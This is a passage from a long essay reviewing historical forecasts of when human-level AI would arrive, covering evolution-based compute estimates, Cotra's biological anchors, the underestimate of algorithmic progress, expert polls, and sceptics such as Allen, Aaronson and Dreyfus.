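The published range is 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from the figures above, but the lower end should be 10^34, a thousand times higher. This error does not change the paper's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. Bostrom repeated the range and the conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

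Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers would need less computing than this. Much of natural selection acts on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. It often works against intelligence, because a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. Engineers could avoid most of this waste by testing directly for intelligence in a simple artificial world. That might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and the paper offers no way to choose between these figures.

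That uncertainty makes the estimate useless for predicting when AI will arrive. Saving a factor of 10^25 would reduce the lowest figure in the table to 10^9 operations a second, which a home computer could already do in 2012. Saving only a factor of 10^5 would leave the highest figure at 10^39, still about 150 years away.

### Whether Earth was lucky

Even the computation needed to simulate all of evolution is an upper limit for general AI only if a rerun would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom imagined a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Simulating a single Earth would then almost certainly fail. But any people in that universe would, like us, find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, since no one evolves to observe the planets where it didn't. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot simply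 treat our own existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare, so our existence is no evidence about the odds. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce observers like us on 10^1000 times as many planets as hard evolution, so this assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000. Many people find it hard to accept that this practically settles the matter without any biology.

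The paper therefore looks for evidence that is informative even under self-sampling. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it also evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Getting from a worm to a crow therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck, though the worm may already have had something that did, such as neurons, which evolved only once. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

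Timing gives another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for a little over another billion. Suppose intelligence required several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, the chance that the last came as early as ours did is roughly (4.5/5.6)^n, where n is the number of steps:

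- 3 steps: 52%
- 7 steps: 22%
- 20 steps: 1%

So there were probably only a few hard steps, and under the model it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The model is also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, because it should then have appeared much sooner.

Most of this evidence suggests that if evolution needed great luck to produce intelligence, the luck came before complex brains appeared. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since engineers already have working artificial neurons. But the evidence only concerns whether AI is feasible, so a forecaster could accept all of it and still choose almost any date.

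### Limits and dates before 2016

Few, if any, well-known forecasters before 2016 based a date for AI on the computing cost of evolution. Moravec used evolution to argue that AI was possible, but used the retina to estimate when it would arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance by 2100. He was cautious because he thought the right software was still missing, not because of the computing cost of evolution. If AI matches people at all cognitive work in the 2030s, it will have arrived sooner than he expected.

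In 2008, Shane Legg noted that matching all of evolution's computing was far out of reach, but argued that people could get the same result with much less, partly because nervous systems are less than a billion years old. He gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2028. Someone could therefore accept a huge estimate of evolution's computing and still expect general AI soon.

Bostrom's position is harder to judge because he did not derive a date from the difficulty of repeating evolution. When he discussed dates in *Superintelligence*, he relied on expert surveys, though he thought they understated the chance that general AI would arrive after 2075 or even 2100. The difficulty of repeating evolution may have contributed to that view.

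*Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, summarises the 2012 paper as arguing that matching evolution's computing would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Readers could have mistaken this for a forecast of when AI would arrive, but the estimate is for the most wasteful known way to produce intelligence, and a more efficient method would need less computing.

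### Why AI did not have to repeat the search

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level. Its training took about 10^23 operations. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, points out that animals' brains performed more operations than that in a single second of evolutionary history. If AI needed as much computing as evolution to reach each level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

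Training takes less computation than evolution partly because each trial provides much more information. An animal's weeks or years of life produce one result for natural selection to act on, whether it left offspring, and that often depends on luck. Training corrects a language model on every word it tries to predict, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion words and word fragments.

The training data also reduces the computation needed. Evolution produced language, counting and argument without examples to copy, whereas a network can start by imitating text written by people who already have these abilities. Cotra estimated that a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, a negligible time compared with hundreds of millions of years of animal life.

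Human data may not replace all of evolution's search. A child can learn a new skill from little experience, and evolution shaped that ability over trials that each lasted a lifetime. Patel thinks current models still lack basic learning abilities of this kind. If models can gain them only by training on tasks that last months, the computing required could rise by many factors of ten. The results in mathematics show that AI can do a great deal without such training, but it may still need it for some jobs.

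### Cotra's 2020 estimate

In 2020, a well-known forecast gave evolution a definite weight for the first time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra forecast the arrival of a "transformative" model, meaning one that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition differs slightly from those used in the surveys, but such a model would have to be close to human level at cognitive work.

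Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then projected when a developer could afford them. The estimates came from six comparisons with biology, known as anchors. Three of them are based on a network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in the "horizon", which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

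| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
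| All animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra's evolution estimate is simpler than the one from 2012. It assumes that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second. With 10^21 such animals alive at once, that makes 10^25 operations a second. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 operations. Astral Codex Ten later gave this total as 10^45, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. The 2012 estimates are speeds for a run of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the lowest speed in the earlier table amounts to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total.

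Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the figure includes the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. Another 10^25 operations a second for the environment would allow about 20 billion a second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10,000 a second for each worm's surroundings. Whether that is enough depends on how realistic the simulated environment has to be, which nobody knows.

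Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started instead from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting it into operations at the human body's rate gave an upper limit of 2 × 10^40, and using the brain's rate gave 6 × 10^40. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but the conversion depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

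Cotra did not expect anyone to need this much computing. She thought it would be easy to improve on natural selection, for example with smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. She still left the figure at 10^41, partly to make up for computing she had not counted.

According to Epoch AI, the finished model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The evolution anchor had little effect on that median. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the brain-like network with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The evolution anchor had more effect on the late dates, because Cotra assumed that AI would not arrive this century if training it took more computing than evolution did. That assumption accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points that fall after 2100.

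### The underestimate of algorithmic progress

By 2026 a median of 2052 looked about twenty years too late to many people, including Cotra, who had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The main mistake was in the projection, not the anchors. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that achieve the same result with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that multiplying actual computing by this gain in efficiency gives "effective" computing. If a laboratory trains with four times as many operations as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective computing has grown twelvefold.

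Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's assumptions with measurements for 2020 to 2025, using an analysis by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The amount of computing grew 3.6-fold a year (the same number by coincidence), and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error.

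Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could improve directly on a narrow test but not on a task that no AI could yet do. Her argument was reasonable, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings. Even the unadjusted rate, a 1.7-fold gain a year, would have been too low. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

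An error in a growth rate compounds every year, so it can matter more than an enormous error in the amount of computing required. The table starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and assumes constant growth:

| Operations needed with 2020 methods | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
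| 10^41 (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow. The right-hand column is not a forecast either, since spending cannot keep rising at this pace indefinitely, and better ways of training networks would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution. But it shows that the choice of anchor matters little when growth is fast, since requirements that differ by a factor of ten billion give dates only nine years apart.

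The same weakness affects the 2012 paper's figure of a century. Shulman and Bostrom projected only the falling cost of hardware, at about 1.4-fold a year, and openly left out better methods because they could not measure them. Better methods and higher spending turned out to matter more than cheaper chips.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a later version of the model that also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. His median was 2043. When Crox recalculated it with the measured growth rates, the median became 2030.

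Researchers still disagree about how fast methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computing any model had used to reach a given level of ability, and found a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that this result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look far more efficient by comparison. The lower estimates are safer for projecting progress at the frontier, but even they are far above Cotra's.

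### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no comparison with biology could predict when general AI would arrive. He wrote it partly as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted human-level AI for about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster must know three things: how much computing is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing, but he thought they knew almost nothing about how much was required, and too little about the growth of knowledge to project it.

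He also thought AI could need less computing than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so brains have to do a vast number of things at once, while a computer can do billions of steps a second in sequence. Some tasks take much less computing when done in sequence. But a forecaster who knows that AI could be more efficient than a brain still doesn't know when anyone will work out how to build it.

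According to Alexander's 2022 account, Yudkowsky conceded that the computing needed for training should fall somewhere between that of evolution, which relies on blind chance, and that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. On Cotra's figures, the range runs from about 10^24 operations for a childhood, before any adjustment, to 10^41 for evolution, which is too wide to help in choosing a year.

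An Astral Codex Ten article partly defended Cotra. Yudkowsky had expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation obsolete, but progress up to early 2026 came mostly from more computing and steadily better methods, as Cotra assumed. Correcting one badly estimated number brings the model close to the dates many people now expect. The article also credited Yudkowsky for arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s either way, because researchers would look for something better if existing methods were too slow.

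Critics of this defence point to the models introduced in 2024 that reason at length before they answer. These models gain ability from the computing used on each question, which Cotra's model did not measure, so the critics see them as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Astral Codex Ten considers them a kink in the trend, too small to explain the error. Calling them a new kind of AI seems an exaggeration, since they are still neural networks trained mainly on text, but they do show that forecasters have to follow more than the computing used in training.

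A more serious reply is that averaging reduces error when the measurements are of the same thing, as when several thermometers measure one temperature, and Cotra's anchors measure different things. Nobody has shown that the computing done by nematodes has any connection with what a language model needs. The extreme anchors cancelled out because they happened to fall on either side of the plausible ones, which does not make the plausible ones right. The arrival of AI around 2030 would not show whether the averaging was sound, because at the measured rate of growth nearly every anchor gives a date close to that.

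Karnofsky defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to limit the range of plausible dates instead of choosing one. It has held up better for that purpose, because it gave a reason to expect transformative AI this century even if it is developed by inefficient methods, and nothing since 2020 has weakened that reason. But Cotra also published probabilities. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, the 8% chance she gave it will have a Brier score of 0.85. The dates Legg gave Kruel in 2011 imply about a 54% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which would score 0.22, although the two were not forecasting quite the same thing.

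## Arguments that human-level AI was far away

Moravec and Kurzweil each extrapolated a trend in computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Many of their contemporaries thought it was centuries away, or that nobody had good reason to expect it within a lifetime. Some extrapolated a different trend. Others argued that AI needed discoveries that would not come from continuing any trend, that nobody knew enough to name a date, or that AI researchers had broken too many promises to be believed.

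### Extrapolating from past progress

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012, after a conference on probability in AI, his old specialty, he estimated how far the subject had come in twenty years. As Hanson recorded in *AI Progress Estimate*, his answer was 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to senior people in other subfields as he met them, about fifteen in all. These are some of their answers:

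| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not recorded |
| Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level before the 20 years began | Not recorded |
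| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

If a field covers 5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate. That leaves 380 years, or until 2392 if counted from 2012. At 10%, the total is 200 years, which leaves 180, or until 2192. Hanson concluded more loosely that at least a century remained at current rates, and perhaps "a great many centuries".

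Hanson's method had advantages. He took what forecasters call an outside view, judging a project by how similar work has gone so far instead of by its plans. Experts know their field's past better than its future, and a question about the past leaves less room for wishful thinking. He also asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes.

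But the arithmetic works only if progress continues at the same average rate, and if human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a similar question, and the answers implied a much shorter wait. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated 107 of them in the same way:

| Time in the subfield | People | Median date implied |
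|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 2162 |
| Everyone | 107 | 2056 |

The same calculation gives a date of 2392 for Hanson's group. He asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap, but the date for the eight veterans in the 2016 survey was still 230 years earlier than the date for his group.

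Researchers who had been in a field longer would give longer times to human-level AI if progress had recently sped up. Suppose a field advances by 0.25 percentage points a year for 16 years, then by 2.5 points a year for four, which takes it 14% of the way. Two researchers could agree on this history and still make different forecasts. One who had watched all 20 years would extrapolate from the average of 0.7 points a year and expect to need another 123 years, while one who arrived four years ago would extrapolate from 2.5 points a year and expect another 34.

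There is good evidence that progress sped up. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's poll, four of the nine people who discussed the pace said the same, and all four answered in May 2014 or later. Three of them dated the change to the previous two to five years, when neural networks became the dominant method in image recognition. Hanson's calculation depended on a steady rate of progress, and his poll had detected the end of that steady rate.

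Critics also objected that "steady" progress had needed explosive growth in computing. At the pace of hardware improvement that Shulman and Bostrom used, tenfold every 6.7 years, another 372 years (from 2020 to 2392) would multiply the computing a given budget buys by about 10^55. GPT-3 took 10^23 operations to train, so the same budget would then buy 10^78, or 10^37 times Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution. It is hard to believe that engineers would need so much more than natural selection did. This conclusion would not hold if computing was never the bottleneck, but Hanson himself has suggested that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms.

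A more natural reading is that the experts' percentages rise slowly at first and quickly at the end. At 10% annual growth, $1 takes 145 years to become $1 million. It reaches $100,000, a tenth of the target, only after 121 years. An investor who extrapolated in a straight line from there would expect the rest to take almost 1,100 years instead of 24.

Straight-line extrapolation failed badly for language. Cardie's 20% implies human-level performance in 2093, and Kautz's 10% implies 2196, but GPT-4.5 passed for a person in five-minute conversations in 2025. Conversation is only part of what their field studies, but the error is too large for disputes over definitions to explain. The assumption about typical subfields failed too. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* had raised the possibility that a few fast-growing subfields would produce the full range of human skills without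 needing contributions from the rest. Something close to that happened when language models took over work in translation, question answering and programming.

Hanson's experts were more accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. They put language well ahead of robotic grasping, and in 2026 robots still lagged far behind chatbots. Dollar's answer of under 1% implies a wait of about two thousand years, which should not be taken literally, but it was a reasonable sign that grasping would be harder to achieve than language.

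### The science that AI was supposed to need

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in response to Kurzweil's date of 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because someone also had to write the software, which required a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further, and their theories become more complicated.

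AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three possible routes to the software for human-level AI: working out how the brain functions, copying a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would slow the first route too much. They thought copying would fail because even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the scanned parts behave. Building from scratch depended on AI research, which seemed to them far from its goal and not speeding up.

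AI Impacts objected that these arguments were not quantitative. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, nobody can tell whether human-level AI will arrive before or after 2045 without measuring both the speed and the distance. Hanson's poll did include numbers.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the combined effect of many discoveries is predictable even though individual discoveries aren't, much as the pressure of a gas can be predicted without knowing the path of each molecule. He denied that software was standing still, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also thought Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the brain's complexity, since the genome must contain its basic design, and the relevant part of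 the genome would compress to about 25 million bytes.

The point about algorithms was good, though one planning problem is little evidence. The point about the genome is weaker than it looks. The genome limits how long the brain's design can be, but a short design can still take a very long time to find.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an earlier essay that Allen and Greaves cited, Kurzweil had made the more general complaint that most forecasters ignore exponential growth, and so expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term. That criticism fits Hanson's extrapolation better than it fits Allen and Greaves, who had considered exponential growth and denied that science follows it.

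Cannon, who was much less well known, gave the best short answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that engineers can model systems they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, which have contributed almost nothing to AI, but the principle was right. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s without a theory of cognition, and still can't explain in detail how those models work.

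Allen and Greaves may still be right about the singularity, because 2045 is nineteen years away and full human-level AI has not arrived. But their reason has held up badly. They said people could not create the software without a deep understanding of cognition. People without that understanding have since created software that writes programs and proves famous theorems, so anyone in 2026 who still expects a long wait needs a different argument.

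### Insight, steady work and scale

Allen and Greaves described science as "unpredictable flashes of insight" scattered through slow laboratory work. Armstrong and Sotala drew a similar contrast between insight and steady "grind", and used it to test forecasts. Grind is fairly predictable even in creative projects. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late. But by their test, a forecast based on grind deserves trust only if the forecaster has shown that grind is all the project needs. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasts of whole brain emulation were among the few that showed this. Forecasts that went straight from the brain's computing power to a date for AI usually skipped that step.

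This standard was sensible, but it would have been a poor guide to which forecasts to believe. Brain emulation met it and is still remote, while the dates given by Moravec and Kurzweil, who did not meet it, may turn out to be close to correct.

Armstrong and Sotala also gave the example of settling whether P equals NP, which, like proving the Riemann hypothesis, requires an unpredictable insight. The question is whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, and it was still open in December 2026. They thought AI might be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know what statement they are trying to prove. Nobody knew what insights about intelligence were missing. The physicist David Deutsch believed in 2012 that AI needed a new theory of knowledge, and others proposed different missing insights.

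In hindsight, the insights are surprisingly hard to find. The ImageNet winners of 2012 used a learning method from the 1980s, and most of what was new was their scale. In December 2017 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quickies* that ten years earlier it had been "far from obvious" that known methods would work so well with just faster computers and more data.

The strongest candidate for an insight is the transformer, a network that researchers at Google designed in 2017. It lets each word of a passage draw directly on every other word, and it trains efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But much of the transformer's value was that it made scaling easier, and GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mostly in size. The reasoning models of 2024 are a mixed case, because rewarding a program for correct answers was an old idea, but few people had expected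 it to teach language models to work through long problems.

On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied about 46% of the growth in effective computing from 2020 to 2025, and larger training runs supplied the rest. The better methods took a great deal of new thinking, but they came as many modest improvements, regular enough for people to estimate an annual rate. Armstrong and Sotala had noticed this effect in computer chips, where the work of thousands of engineers averages out to steady progress. They did not expect it in AI, and neither did most people who thought AI needed a great idea.

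The Riemann proof further blurs the distinction between insight and steady work, because Claude was the product of large training runs and accumulated engineering. Once steady work can produce a machine that has mathematical insights, forecasters can no longer cite the need for insight as a reason not to estimate dates.

The claim that AI needed a conceptual revolution before it could do impressive intellectual work was wrong. It was probably the most respectable reason for expecting human-level AI to take a long time. Patel and LeCun both think present models still lack something basic about learning, though, and they may be right.

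### Radical uncertainty

In a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's habit of finding exponential curves everywhere. He had studied AI before moving to quantum computing, and human-level AI looked to him like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He doubted that the singularity would come before 2045, or even 2300. He saw little point in working on such a hard question while much easier ones were still unanswered.

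Hanson replied in *Aaronson on Singularity*. He agreed that hand-coded AI was probably far off, but expected brain emulation within about half a century. He also argued that studying the subject can reduce our ignorance of it, and that academics were neglecting it mainly because it sounded silly. He was right about the neglect, although emulation was a poor example.

On a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but his "uncertainty was in the exponent", and for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He repeated the claim when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

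He returned to that conversation in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023). He wrote that his mistake was to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He had demanded good evidence that AI would come soon, and when he found none, he acted as if it would come late, a claim that also needed evidence. He concluded that nobody should use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume that things will stay much as they are.

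A simple calculation supports him. Suppose someone in 2009 was truly uncertain about the exponent and spread their belief evenly over the powers of ten from 1 year to 10,000. Each of the four steps (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, and so on) gets 25%. The chance of arrival within 17 years, by 2026, is log₁₀(17) ÷ 4, or 31%. If the range starts at ten years instead of one, the chance is 8%, rising to 20% by 2050. Both ranges are invented, and the results depend on them. But neither justifies ignoring the next few decades, so real uncertainty about AI should have alarmed people more than it did. The wider range even gives a higher chance of arrival by 2026 than any of the surveys from 2009 to 2013 did, except on the third-grade exam.

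Aaronson defended his earlier view by arguing that hardly anyone had foreseen how AI would advance. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a revolutionary "key" to AI, and nobody did. The few who came close, especially Kurzweil, made such precise predictions about so many other things that Aaronson could not believe their method was sound. Even in 2023, he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened.

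Several specialists agreed in the comments. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that around 2010 theorists thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory suggested that such progress was impossible with any method in sight. New methods might have taken a hundred years or a thousand. Unlike Aaronson, Belkin's colleagues were relying on a theory that was wrong. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that Kurzweil's reasoning seemed poor to him, but Kurzweil's predictions had been better than his own. He had never resolved this conflict, though over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil.

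The defence excuses forecasters for not foreseeing the method, but it doesn't excuse their forecasts of the date. They could have given human-level AI a fair chance of arriving by 2030 without foreseeing transformers. Legg did so in 2009 with a partly mistaken idea of the method, and Kurzweil did so with a largely mistaken one. Aaronson also admitted that in 2014 he thought a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be far better than Eugene Goostman, and wondered why the experts weren't trying it. The idea was sound, but he dropped it because he assumed they had a good reason that he didn't know.

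He changed his mind in stages. By the end of 2017 he thought it plausible that people would eventually face intelligences greater than their own, if civilisation survived the next century. During the pandemic he became convinced that an AI revolution was imminent, and then took a position at OpenAI. His record is better than the 2009 podcast suggests, because he revised his view before the release of ChatGPT made that easy to do.

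Mark Srednicki, a physicist, commented on the 2023 post that radical uncertainty was still the correct position, and that he had seen nothing to suggest even human-level AI was close. His benchmark was an AI that could start from elementary facts alone and find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Less than three years later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about primes. That doesn't meet his benchmark, since Claude had the whole mathematical literature to learn from, but it does suggest that seeing no signs of human-level AI was weak evidence that it was far away.

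### The record of failed promises

The most popular argument for distant dates was that AI researchers had been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and had failed to deliver, so their new promises should be discounted. Muehlhauser checked this history in 2016 by reading several accounts of the field and tracing many predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about general AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

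Some of the early forecasts deserve their bad reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

Other famous examples are less damning in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs involving rough terrain, flexible handling of objects or dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also misspelled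 the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

There was only one great wave of failed promises about general AI, not the two that some people remember. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against overselling. The main collection of predictions contains only three for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on trends in computing power.

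Even in the first wave, opinion was more cautious than the quotations suggest. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, and notes that respondents to modern surveys expected a shorter wait. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the median forecast will have been eight years too early after 58 years, which would be very accurate for a group with a reputation for hype.

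Discounting the boldest early forecasts was right. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he allowed. Multiplying the waits in other forecasts by four moves Good's predicted date from 1978 to 2026 and puts the end of Simon's twenty-year forecast at 2040, and both dates now look plausible. This is largely luck, since one chess match is no basis for a correction factor. The same factor would move Legg's 2011 forecast from 2028 to 2079, making it much less accurate if AI arrives anywhere near 2028.

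The correction fails for later forecasters because they already knew the history. Most had lowered their expectations before anyone asked them, so a reader who discounted their answers was correcting for the same mistake twice. The failures of the 1960s also gave little reason to favour 2100 over 2040. If Simon's optimism was no evidence of when AI would come, the right response was to look for other evidence, such as the price of computing or the results of learning programs, rather than assume the opposite.

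Critics who attacked the methods of the period, and not just its optimism, were more useful. Muehlhauser had expected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* to be poor, but after reading it he judged that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of the day. Some readers took the broader wording literally and applied his argument to machines that learn from examples, where it doesn't hold.

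Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted the methods of his time but did not conclude that human-level AI was far away. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one whose function was spread over many parts, with no single component doing a simple, describable job. This is a fair description of a neural network. He thought that inventing such a computer would take "very penetrating insights" and gave no date.

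## Machine learning researchers, physicists and other outsiders compared

Forecasters in different lines of work gave very different dates for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* divides the people in MIRI's collection of public predictions into four groups and gives a median date for each. The table covers predictions made since 2000 and shows how far off each median would be if human-level AI arrived in 2030, 2040 or 2050.

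| Group | People | Median date | If AI arrives in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 1 year late | 9 years early | 19 years early |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 3 years late | 7 years early | 17 years early |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 21 years late | 11 years late | 1 year late |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 71 years late | 61 years late | 51 years late |

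Futurists or AGI researchers will have been closest if AI arrives before 2042, and other AI researchers if it arrives between 2042 and 2076. But two of the groups have only six members, and the sorting was rough. Grace (2015) explains in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that a colleague did it quickly, using personal knowledge and some web searches. Grace also suggests that the colleague may have classed people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' median is early partly because of how they were chosen.

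Surveys give a similar order, with somewhat later dates for most groups:

| Group | Public statements | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 (Kruel), 2040 (AGI-09), 2040 (Müller and Bostrom) |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 (Kruel), 2050 (most-cited authors), 2061 (2016 survey) |
| Futurists and enthusiasts | 2031 | About 2050 (Klein's online poll) |
| Others | 2101 | 2085 (Bainbridge's panel) |

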